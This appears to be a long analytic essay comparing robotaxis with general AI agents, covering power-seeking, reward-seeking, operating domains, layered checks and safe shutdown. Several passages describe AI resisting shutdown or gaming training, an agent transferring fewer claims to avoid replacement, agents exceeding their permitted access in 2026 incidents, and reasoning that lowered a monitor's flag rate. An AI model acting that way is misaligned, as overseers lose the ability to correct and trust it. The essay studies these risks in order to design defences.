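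General models can make such connections. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect its later training. In some cases it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced and become more likely in future. The researchers had not tried to elicit this, and the test environments did not mention training. In their examples, the model appeared to think that its developers shared the goals it was protecting. But a model could use the same reasoning to protect goals its developers did not want, by behaving well until training was over.

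The car's limited controls only partly explain why robotaxis show no power-seeking. A car could gain little power through them, because a driving model that outputs only a path, or steering and acceleration, cannot copy itself, buy computing power or win over an official. But steering and acceleration are enough to avoid shutdown in some cases, for example by driving away from a tow truck or blocking a depot gate. The planner has no reason to do either, because nothing in its model links a tow truck to the end of its own operation.

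Suppose engineers gave a robotaxi's planner an estimate of the chance that an approaching vehicle would take the car out of service, to help it cooperate with recovery crews. If they also gave the planner an objective that counted deliveries over a whole shift, the estimate could lead the car to drive away from those crews, even if its controls stayed the same. To prevent this, the engineers would have to exclude interruptions by authorised people from the penalty for lost progress, or forbid evasion outright.

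### Scoring each trajectory and learning between trips

In most trajectory planners, a fuller battery or a cleaner lidar does not raise a trajectory's score, although both would help on later trips. The car therefore has no incentive to accumulate anything.

This safeguard is separate from the short horizon. A planner that looked only eight seconds ahead could still earn points for every option left open at the end, and it would be seeking power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, on a very small scale. Ordinary driving includes something similar, since a car that keeps its distance from a lorry has more ways to avoid a collision. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options. Their definition of power-seeking covers this sort of caution as well as resistance to shutdown,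 so some of the behaviour the theorem predicts is not dangerous.

A robotaxi's lack of learning during a trip explains the least about why it shows no power-seeking. Turner's optimal agents don't learn either, yet most avoid shutdown when they maximise average reward. A language model's weights also usually stay fixed while people use it, but the model can still reason about its training.

Fixed weights prevent a car from learning mid-ride to ignore its remote assistants because doing so gets it there sooner. But a developer can accidentally train the same habit into the whole fleet between releases. If training penalised every request for help as lost time, the next version might make fewer requests, even when it needed help. This could happen without anyone programming the software to avoid oversight, and without the software having any concept of oversight.

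### Varied training and reward-seeking

The last possible explanation is that developers train driving software for a single task. Research on language models suggests why this might matter. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, or aiming for whatever the grader will score highly instead of the intended task.

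Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a skill specific to that environment gets all 10,000. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, each specific skill gets only 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still improve through all 10,000. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model that leads to a similar hypothesis, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the training is varied enough.

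The prediction that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely also implies that less varied training makes it less likely. This fits robotaxis, because general strategies have less of an advantage in a system that trains for one task. But the prediction doesn't test whether narrow training explains why robotaxis show no power-seeking, since it only compares more varied with less varied training and doesn't establish that a single task is narrow enough to prevent reward-seeking. Driving software also trains on many streets, weather conditions and kinds of traffic, so its training is varied even though it covers only one task.

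Reward-seeking is also different from power-seeking. A car that sought reward over one simulated trip might merely exploit a mistake in the scoring, like those Knox and colleagues found in published reward functions. Controlling its grader would be useful only if the car had an objective that extended beyond one trip and knew more.

Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader would reward one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement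 learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the original result.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a different account of how training spreads traits that nobody rewarded. They show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that an observer can recognise in a model's outputs, one training step changes its average level T by:

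ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step changes that output's probability. Cov, the covariance, measures whether the two tend to rise together. If 10% of outputs show a trait and the step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the trait's share rises to 15%. If no output shows the trait, its share stays at zero, however useful it would have been.

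Reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviour that occurs. If nobody in a driving simulation ever tries to withdraw the simulated car, the car cannot earn more reward by preventing a withdrawal. This is a firmer reason for the absence of power-seeking in robotaxis than the variety of their training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general point that training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected.

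Narrow training does not, in general, protect against unwanted traits. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with just 1,600 questions per run. They rewarded only correct answers, but each prompt included an answer that someone had supposedly suggested. When the suggestion was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing, so the models learned to defer to suggestions.

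### What the absence proves

Thousands of robotaxis drive themselves every day without seeking power, so acting autonomously in the physical world is not enough on its own to make an agent seek it.

Robotaxis lack several ingredients of power-seeking at once, so they do not show which absence matters most. The most important seems to be that the planner does not represent its own shutdown, because without that representation it cannot deliberately resist shutdown, however far ahead it plans. If engineers added this representation, the planner's short horizon and its separate scoring of each trajectory would still discourage precautions that lower the immediate score. Researchers could test this in simulation by giving a car an eight-hour objective and a depot that sometimes takes the car out of service, then adding or removing one ingredient at a time.

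The absence of power-seeking in robotaxis is not evidence against instrumental convergence, because nobody expected a robotaxi to seek power, just as nobody expects it of a thermostat. Carlsmith's argument explicitly concerns systems with properties that a robotaxi lacks, so Waymo's record is not evidence that more general agents will be safe.

The robotaxi is a more informative example than the thermostat because it plans, predicts other people's behaviour and can kill someone. By Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, it is more autonomous than a language model with tools and has more effect on its environment. If these two properties made an agent seek power, the robotaxi would be more likely to do so than the language model. A regulator who ranked AI systems by these properties alone would therefore misjudge their risk of power-seeking, though not their risk of accidents.

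The driving software is also only part of the system. The fleet software plans hours ahead to maximize profit, and it already passes the test in the horizon example, because it can predict that a flat battery will interrupt service and prevent this by sending the car to charge. In Bostrom's terms, charging is self-preservation and resource acquisition, but it is harmless because the interruption it prevents is a flat battery and not a person's decision. If the same software could predict that a regulator or an engineer was about to halt the fleet, and had some way to delay them, delaying them would be the more profitable choice by the same calculation.

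Companies have even longer horizons. Waymo seeks permits for new areas and has argued against giving cities a veto over its service. These are ordinary ways for a business to seek influence, and people at the company choose them. Carlsmith counts corporations as human agents for this reason, but adds that this doesn't make them harmless. A robotaxi that doesn't seek power can still increase the power of the company that owns it. That is a matter more for competition law and transport policy than for the design of planning software.

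Foundation models make it less certain that future robotaxis will show no power-seeking. A model such as Gemini is trained on a great deal of text about companies, regulators and machines that people switch off, and Waymo uses Gemini to train one component of its driving software. But Carlsmith's condition concerns the models that a system uses to make its plans, so knowledge that never affects the choice of path does not satisfy it. In the driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested, even a stated reason for turning left or right had only a small effect on the path, so knowledge about regulators would probably have even less effect.

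That could change even if the car gets no new controls. A company might let a language model plan a car's whole working day, remember earlier days and negotiate with remote staff about when to come in for repairs. The car would still only drive, but its software would plan hours ahead, represent the people who can stop it and have a way to influence them.

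## Specifying an operating domain for a general AI agent

A robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) defines a finite set of conditions for its engineers to test. A general AI agent, meaning a system built on a language or multimodal model that plans and uses tools across many kinds of task, usually has no such domain. The same product may book a flight and then rewrite a payroll script, so it is unclear which conditions its tests should cover. Several proposals would give each deployed agent its own written domain. Limits on money, tools and time are fairly easy to write down, but limits that depend on what people mean, or on what else the model can do, are much harder.

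### Khlaaf's case for an operating envelope

In early 2023, auditors mostly tested AI models for general properties without asking where anyone would use them. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that such an assessment is "intractable" because a model with almost unlimited applications has almost unlimited risks. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. By the same logic, a company that wants to use one model for both medical advice and advertising should assess it separately for each use.

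Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment. Alignment concerns whether a system does what people intend, or what engineers would call meeting its requirements. Safety concerns harm to others, including harm from a system that works as intended. A robotaxi that moves into the correct lane for its turn has met a requirement, but it has driven unsafely if another driver had to brake hard to let it in.

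Khlaaf's version of an ODD has five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Some of Khlaaf's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which someone uses the system | Health, finance, law |
| Users | Everyone involved, including people who never touch the system | End users, data labellers, people whose data the system uses |
| Vector | Where a problem enters | Training data, source code, sensors, interface |
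| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might treat worse | Race, age, disability, language |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Money, data, computing power, staff |

Assessors choose an application, then work through combinations of the other categories and ask what could go wrong. One of Khlaaf's examples combines "health", "end user", "training data" and "race" to identify a hazard in which a skin cancer classifier misses cancers in people with darker skin because its training images include too few of them. Each hazard gets a severity grade from 1 to 4 and a frequency grade from A to E. This one is 2B, meaning critical and probable. Developers then add a remedy, grade the hazard again and repeat until they have dealt with every unacceptable risk.

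Even if assessors use only the main entries in each list, one application produces 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations. Many of these will be irrelevant, and the rest are only prompts for thought, so two teams could find different hazards. The grades are also uncertain. Khlaaf leaves estimating frequencies to later research because nobody yet has a good way to do it for machine learning.

An SAE-style ODD makes it possible to tell whether a car is inside its domain at a given moment. Khlaaf's categories cannot do this for an agent, because most of them describe how harm arises and whom it affects. Someone still has to specify the conditions in which the agent may work.

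### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, come closer to a domain that someone could check. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of a US bank regulator, and the working draft comes out of MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. A profile covers one agent as a particular institution has set it up, and claims that the agent works reliably within this scope:

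S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

- T is the autonomy tier.
- O is the operational design domain.
- A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action.
- C is the set of controls around the agent, such as spending caps and approval steps.

Hsu and colleagues list actions separately because a general AI agent can do many more kinds of things than carry passengers. They define 12 classes of action, ordered roughly by how hard each is to undo, from reading a record to creating another agent.

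The tiers run from T0, for agents that only read or suggest, to T4, for agents that act without approval and must reach a safe state by themselves when they cannot continue. Hsu and colleagues adapted them partly from SAE's levels, but a tier depends on what people actually do rather than the role designers gave them. If a bank requires staff to approve every significant action, but the logs show that they do so by reflex, the agent counts as T3 instead of T2.

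The draft lists 52 candidate use cases for the operating domain across nine business lines, including complaint handling, mortgage origination and insurance claims. Each use case also needs details of the customers, data, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues call the list preliminary and expect to standardise only the format, leaving institutions to write each domain themselves.

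When an agent meets a request, resource or situation outside its assessed domain, it has to halt, refuse or escalate, as its profile specifies. For example, a market research agent should refuse to act on a margin call (a demand that an investor put up more money), even if its underlying model could do so. The draft treats recognising the boundary and following an escalation rule as separate tests. This seems right, since Waymo's cars had a procedure for closed lanes but sometimes failed to detect that they were in one.

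Profiles also expire, and the draft's two worked examples are valid for a month or until the model, tools or controls change materially. This is stricter than California's robotaxi rules, which let a company update its driving software without new permission.

The scheme does not cover a completely general agent. Some banks run platforms on which employees build their own agents, and BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees do so. Hsu and colleagues concede that a single profile for such a platform would be too broad to be meaningful. They instead propose a ceiling, which states the most that any agent on the platform can do. Nobody has yet shown that profiles reduce failures, and Hsu and colleagues describe compiling them for real agents as the next step.

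### Domains in aviation and rail

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) has spread furthest in industries that already certify machines. In guidance from 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes an "operational domain", which describes the conditions for the whole system, from an ODD, which describes those for the machine-learning part in finer detail. A phrase such as "clear daylight" may be enough for a pilot, but engineers need more detail to know which images to collect.

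An operating domain can be specified in exact numbers, as it was for the runway detector that Dario and colleagues used to test monitors. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, roll no more than 10° to either side, and have its nose level or up to 8° down. Because these limits are numerical, the researchers could check the public training set against them, and they found that only 64% of its 12,212 images were inside the domain.

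European aviation guidance also expects applicants to demonstrate that an ODD is complete, with no untested gaps. Stefani (2026) points out that an ODD is often "a mere list", which does not demonstrate coverage. The rules are still developing, and in June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants "What should the system not be used for?" The answers would be much like the prohibited list in a profile.

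A German specification from 2025 defines an ODD for AI systems in railways. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) give the example of software that looks for faulty welds in photographs. The software's ODD limits image brightness, rotation (up to 30° either way) and the position of the part (up to 5 mm off). The researchers, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, believe the approach from automated driving could serve every use of AI. Their example is weak support for such a broad claim, because many inputs, such as a customer's complaint, have no brightness or angle to limit. Rail companies also use AI only in functions that are not critical to safety.

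### A domain for a refund agent

A narrow office job is a fairer test of specifying an operating domain for an AI agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones by their tasks and tools. For example, an airline's support agent might be able to look up tickets and issue refunds, but not browse the internet or run code. The table gives an invented specification for a similar agent at an online shop that sells household goods and receives about 200 refund claims a day. Anything not in the table is outside the domain.

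| Part | Limit |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Decide claims for items that are late, missing, broken or unwanted |
| Prohibited tasks | Injury claims, legal threats, bank disputes, account changes, creating other agents |
| Tools | Order lookup, parcel tracking, refund payment, message to the customer, transfer to staff |
| Data | The customer's own orders and messages, and the refund policy |
| Users | Signed-in customers writing in English or Spanish |
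| Orders | Placed in the last 60 days |
| Spending cap | The price paid, up to $100 a refund, $200 a customer each month, and $10,000 a day for all copies of the agent together |
| Run length | 20 tool calls or ten minutes per claim |
| Exit conditions | A limit reached, a prohibited task, contradictory records, a tool that fails twice, or a customer who asks for a person |
| Fallback | Make no further payment, save the case, tell the customer and transfer it to staff |

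Suppose a customer reports that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The tracking record shows delivery three days ago, so the agent refunds $60. If the customer adds that the lamp gave her an electric shock, the claim falls outside the domain, even though the order and price are the same, so the agent pays nothing and transfers the case. Hsu and colleagues would call this a T4 agent because it reaches a safe state before anyone steps in. Its payments belong to a class they rate as irreversible, but the shop could make them easier to undo by holding each one for an hour.

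The daily cap covers all copies of the agent because they can all make the same mistake, as robotaxis do. If a flaw made the agent pay $100 to anyone who used a certain phrase, and 3,000 people used it, the cap per refund alone would allow a $300,000 loss. The daily cap would stop payments at $10,000 a day, though it would also delay honest customers' refunds until the next day.

Claims that leave the domain also share the same staff. If 10% of claims leave, an employee who can handle 25 a day receives 20 and might keep up. If a faulty kettle raises the share to 50%, the employee receives 100 and falls behind by 75 a day. Pausing the agent would make this worse, because its easy claims would join the queue.

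Khlaaf's categories help with a different problem, harm inside the domain. Combining "end user", "input data" and "language" suggests that the agent might reject valid claims more often when they are written in poor English. The shop could test this by submitting the same claims in fluent and broken English and comparing the results. The specification alone would not reveal the problem, since all of these claims satisfy it.

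### Where the match with a robotaxi fails

The next table compares this domain with that of the invented city robotaxi.

| Part | City robotaxi | Refund agent | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Two mapped districts | Five tools in the shop's systems | Well |
| Numerical limits | 70 km/h, or 40 km/h in moderate rain | Spending caps | Well: software can check both before the system acts |
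| Surroundings | Rain, visibility, light, road surface | State of the order, type of claim | Partly: the order is on record, but no instrument measures the type of claim |
| Other people | Drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | Customers, a few of whom lie | Badly: honest and dishonest customers can send identical messages |
| Length of a plan | About eight seconds, constantly replaced | Up to ten minutes | Badly: the agent can work towards one result for its whole run |
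| Stopped state | A stationary car, perhaps in traffic | An unpaid claim in a queue | The agent's is usually safer |
| Abilities outside the domain | Almost none | Writing code, giving legal advice and much else | Not at all |

### Language has no ready list of attributes

Roads have obvious attributes, such as speed limits and lanes, but a message can be about anything. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes an attempt to define a domain for text. The model must count how often a coin changes sides in a written story, and any story with more than two flips is outside the domain. This boundary is clear, but checking it requires counting the flips, which is the task itself, so a model that miscounts may also misjudge whether a story is inside its domain.

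A general agent's operating domain is best specified by the case and the action instead of the wording of the request. In a shop, for example, the price, order date and delivery status come from the database, so the payment tool can check them whatever the customer writes. The domain's attributes can include permission as well as physical conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not permitted to at certain hours.

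The agent still relies on the model to identify the type of claim. If one claim in 500 mentions an injury, the shop receives one such claim every two and a half days. If the agent mistakes 2% of those for ordinary damage, it mishandles about three a year. A shop might accept that, especially if staff review a sample of closed claims, but a clinic that used an agent to sort patients' messages probably should not accept the same error rate.

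### Nothing can sense a user's intent

Drivers have this problem too. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) describes two vehicles approaching a narrow stretch of road, where each has to act on a belief about the other that may be wrong. But a driver who means to yield usually slows down, which soon makes the intention visible, while a customer who lies about a broken lamp may never give any such sign.

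The shop can leave intent out of the domain and limit the cost of wrong guesses. Suppose 3% of claims are fraudulent and the average claim is $40. If the agent approves every claim, it pays out $12,000 for fraudulent ones per 10,000 claims. A detector that catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims would flag 240 fraudulent claims and 485 honest ones. About two-thirds of the flagged claims are honest, so rejecting them all would be unfair. But if an employee can reliably check each one for $5, the shop spends $3,625 on checks and avoids $9,600 in fraudulent payments.

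Fraudsters also adapt to the agent's limits, unlike the rain an automated vehicle might encounter. Someone who learns of the $100 cap may split a large claim into several small ones, so the specification needs the monthly cap per customer too.

This approach works only if the harm can be measured in money. If an agent answers questions about dangerous chemicals, one wrong guess about a user's intent could get people killed, and a spending cap would not help. The agent's domain would have to exclude the most dangerous subjects, even for people with good reasons to ask.

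Some decisions are hard even when the customer's intent is clear. A customer might miss the 60-day deadline because of a death in the family, and a sensible employee might pay anyway. Rakow and colleagues propose that a domain also include priorities among values and rules for when a system must hand over a decision. The shop could use such a rule to send hardship cases to staff.

### A confined model keeps its other abilities

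The Gemini-derived part of a Waymo car's software can influence only how the car drives. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) suggests that a stated context and jurisdiction can likewise turn a general-purpose model into a specialised "Job Performer". This is too optimistic if the context consists only of instructions, because instructions change what the model is likely to do but leave it able to write code or give legal advice.

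Removing tools works better. Hsu and colleagues list leaving out a capability altogether as one control, and a model that cannot run code can do little with its skill at writing it. The ban on creating other agents helps for a similar reason. Hsu and colleagues warn that several agents can together do what none of them is allowed to do alone, for instance if one retrieves data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it.

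The refund agent still has one very broad output, the message to the customer. That message could contain bad legal advice or a promise of $1,000. The shop could restrict the agent to approved sentences with blanks for the amount and date. Its output would then be nearly as narrow as a car's, but the shop would lose much of the benefit of using a language model.

Removing tools also leaves the model's knowledge intact. Unlike a robotaxi's planner, which does not represent its own shutdown, the refund agent's model has learned about managers, audits and companies replacing software. It could in principle infer that it may be replaced if it transfers too many claims to staff, and so transfer fewer. The domain only limits the damage, to $10,000 a day and some misleading messages.

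## Keeping a general AI agent inside its domain

A written domain restrains a general AI agent only if something checks the agent's behaviour against it. Some limits are easy to enforce. For example, a payment tool can block any refund above $100. Others depend on what the agent plans, the state of the systems around it, and what happens once it starts acting. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a 2026 position paper by Saddek Bensalem and colleagues, proposes a separate check for each of these three factors.

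### Three checks at three moments

The paper's example is a care-home robot that a language model directs. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 pm, see whether the residents are drinking enough, bring water if they need it, and leave them alone during rest periods. The robot's plan has to pass three layers:

- The user layer compares the plan with the request, the home's rules and ethical limits before the robot has observed anything. It would reject a plan to enter a bedroom during rest hours, or to cross a bathroom with the cameras on.
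- The operational layer checks whether the building is currently in a state that the robot's certified domain covers. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. It allows a dimly lit corridor, but only below a set speed.
- The functional layer monitors the robot as it moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and it limits the force of the arm. If furniture blocks the way in Room 18, it reports this to the layers above, which can revise the plan.

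The shop's refund agent could use the same division. When a customer claims $60 for a broken lamp, the user layer would check that the planned refund follows the policy and that nobody has mentioned an injury. The operational layer would check the order date, the customer's monthly total and whether parcel tracking is working. During the run, the functional layer would count tool calls and confirm that the payment goes out once, for $60. This use of the functional layer is a loose adaptation, because the paper's version mostly concerns physical movement.

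Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. A plan doesn't show whether Room 15 is closed, and knowing that a corridor is open doesn't show whether a resident will step into it. A single program could run checks at all three moments, but they would count that as three layers with hidden boundaries, so their claim is partly a matter of definition. Their practical advice to make the boundaries explicit is still sound, because engineers can then test each layer separately and find out which one failed.

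### The autonomy envelope

The operational layer also decides how much freedom the agent has inside its domain. Bensalem and colleagues call this the autonomy envelope:

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

Here ŵ is the system's estimate of the current state of the world, L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint, where it must wait for software or a person to check its work. If the domain allows the agent to act, the envelope determines how freely it may do so. A car that slows down and stops changing lanes in thin fog is working within a smaller envelope.

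The table gives invented envelopes for the refund agent.

| Conditions | Level | Permitted actions | Longest run before a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems working | Acts alone | All five tools, refunds up to $100 | 20 tool calls |
| Parcel tracking has failed | Staff approve each refund | The other four tools | 5 tool calls |
| Refunds running at three times the usual rate | Suggests only | Order lookup, transfer to staff | 2 tool calls |

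When conditions get worse, the layer has to reduce the agent's freedom. Restoring that freedom takes more care than reducing it. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that greater autonomy requires more structure. They would expand autonomy only when each kind of assurance has a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a named person to escalate to.

If the agent leaves its domain or suffers a critical failure, it goes to its minimal risk condition. SAE uses this term for a car's stopped state. Bensalem and colleagues use it for the planned response that brings the agent to a safe state. This response may restrict the plan or hand control to a person. The refund agent's fallback, which ends with a transfer to staff, would qualify as such a response.

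### What three good layers add up to

Suppose each layer does its job in 99% of runs. The chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, so:

P(safe) ≥ 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

This bound holds whether or not the failures are related. If they were independent, the answer would be 0.99³, which is also about 0.97.

Three layers give a lower figure than one because each checks for a different kind of mistake, so a run is safe only if all three work. If they all checked for the same mistake and failed independently, they would back each other up, and a mistake would get past all three only once in a million times.

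A weak layer therefore limits the total even if the other layers improve. Bensalem and colleagues give illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the care-home robot's layers, for a guaranteed total of only 0.77. If failing sensors reduce the operational layer to 0.75, the guaranteed total drops to 0.62, and improving the other two layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73.

These figures apply to whole runs. A figure for each step means much less, because a long run has many steps. If an agent independently stays inside its domain with probability 0.99 at each step, the chance that it completes 100 steps without leaving is:

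0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete 99% of such runs inside the domain, the agent could leave it only about once in 10,000 steps, assuming failures are independent. If all the failures fell in the same few runs, perhaps because someone had set up those runs wrongly, 99% of runs could stay inside even at the original rate.

Checkpoints limit how long an exit lasts. In a 100-step run, an agent that never returned to its domain by itself would spend an average of 37 steps outside it. If a checkpoint every ten steps always caught the exit and brought the agent back, the average would fall to about five. This is the main benefit of a small H, but a person would have to make ten checks per run or trust software to make them.

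Nobody can yet measure these probabilities well for language-model agents. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so ordinary statistics for independent trials do not apply, and a new model requires new measurements. Bensalem and colleagues therefore present their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates that a company could use today.

### Stopping software safely

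Stopping a program is usually harmless, but a stationary car can block an ambulance. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) complains that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes a definition of a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, and halting an agent does not always achieve this.

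If someone stops the refund agent after it has paid a customer $60 but before it has recorded the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that current systems for restoring agents can repeat payments in this way. Ordinary software attaches a unique key to each request so that the payment system can reject a duplicate. A language model may write the request differently the second time, so a key based on the request might not match. The shop could base the key on the claim number instead.

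The Saga pattern, which dates from 1987, is another method for handling half-finished work. Each step has a compensating action, and after a failure the software runs these actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes the pattern as the basis of several recent agent systems. The refund agent might correct the record and then cancel the payment, but it could not unsend its message to the customer, only send another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of rollback the most demanding form of interruption, partly because the tools themselves have to provide ways to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo effects outside the agent.

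Rollback also fails if the agent makes the same mistake again. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model annotated the runs, so these counts are approximate.

In other cases, stopping the agent does harm. If an agent answers bank disputes due by midnight, halting it at 11 pm loses every case that staff cannot finish within the hour. The agent's minimal risk condition has to include someone who can take over in time, much as a Level 3 car needs a driver who can respond.

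*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that stopping an agent may not stop the tasks it has delegated, scheduled or launched. If a stop order has an independent 0.99 probability of reaching each of 100 such tasks, there is a 63% chance that at least one keeps running. In a test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user interrupted a single 30-second command, and the software immediately reported that it had aborted, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect.

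*Safe AI Evaluation* recommends a shutdown controller that keeps its own records of what each agent has started, and the agents must not be able to alter those records. To shut down an agent, the controller cancels its running and pending tasks, disables its schedules and withdraws its access. Some tasks start when an agent's regular signal disappears, so the controller has to disable those before it stops the agent.

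Somebody also needs the authority and knowledge to order a stop. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing agents. But Perez found binding rules in only seven of forty governance instruments, and none of the forty fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

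### The 2026 incidents as domain exits

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

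These incidents look like undetected domain exits. The intended domain was an isolated practice network, and the models carried on as if they were in one when actual conditions no longer matched it. A car fails in much the same way when it drives past a closure sign without recognising it. Anthropic said in its first account, in July, that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. One of the incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

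The September assessment complicates the comparison. Anthropic now thinks that the models had considerable evidence that the systems were real and interpreted it in ways that favoured continuing. It examined three of the incidents in depth.

| Model | How it interpreted its surroundings | What it did | Nearest equivalent on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence | Continued | A car detects floodwater, slows down and drives on |
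| Internal research model | Investigated, wrongly decided that the internet was a replica, then realised its mistake | Stopped | A car passes a closure sign, then recognises the cones and stops |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise included it | Continued | A car uses a road that nobody remembered to exclude |

Only the internal model's case fits an undetected exit well. That model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Opus 4.7 had detected that its target was real, but it had no boundary to compare this with because none of the instructions stated which systems were in scope. The fault was in the specification, which seemed to allow whatever the model could reach.

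Mythos 5 is the hardest case to compare with a car, because a robotaxi may give too little weight to a row of cones, but its software does not generate reasons to think the cones are imaginary. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could evidently detect the boundary but did so less well while pursuing the task. When Anthropic edited the evidence to make the simulation less plausible, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

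Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in much more ordinary tasks. In 72% of their failed runs, something contradicted the agent's mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction, so better detection alone would not be enough.

The model's explanations also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. This is a strong argument for an operational layer that ignores the agent's account of where it is. Here the layer could have been as simple as a test of the internet connection before each run, which would have exposed the error. Anthropic believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented all four incidents.

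Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. A connection test would not have helped, because the model was supposed to be connected. The model stayed within its domain but breached its autonomy envelope by exceeding its permitted actions.

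Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because the test was designed to provoke such behaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

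### Where agents are harder to bound than cars

People can deliberately move an agent's boundary. In a benchmark that Bensalem and colleagues cite, leading language models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their assigned domain, and 71% when those requests were disguised. For disguised requests, a domain check that poor would lower the three-layer guarantee from 0.97 to about 0.27, even with the other two layers at 0.99. The best defence is to base the check on records that the adversary cannot change, such as the order date in the shop's database. This works less well for agents whose whole task is to read what strangers send them.

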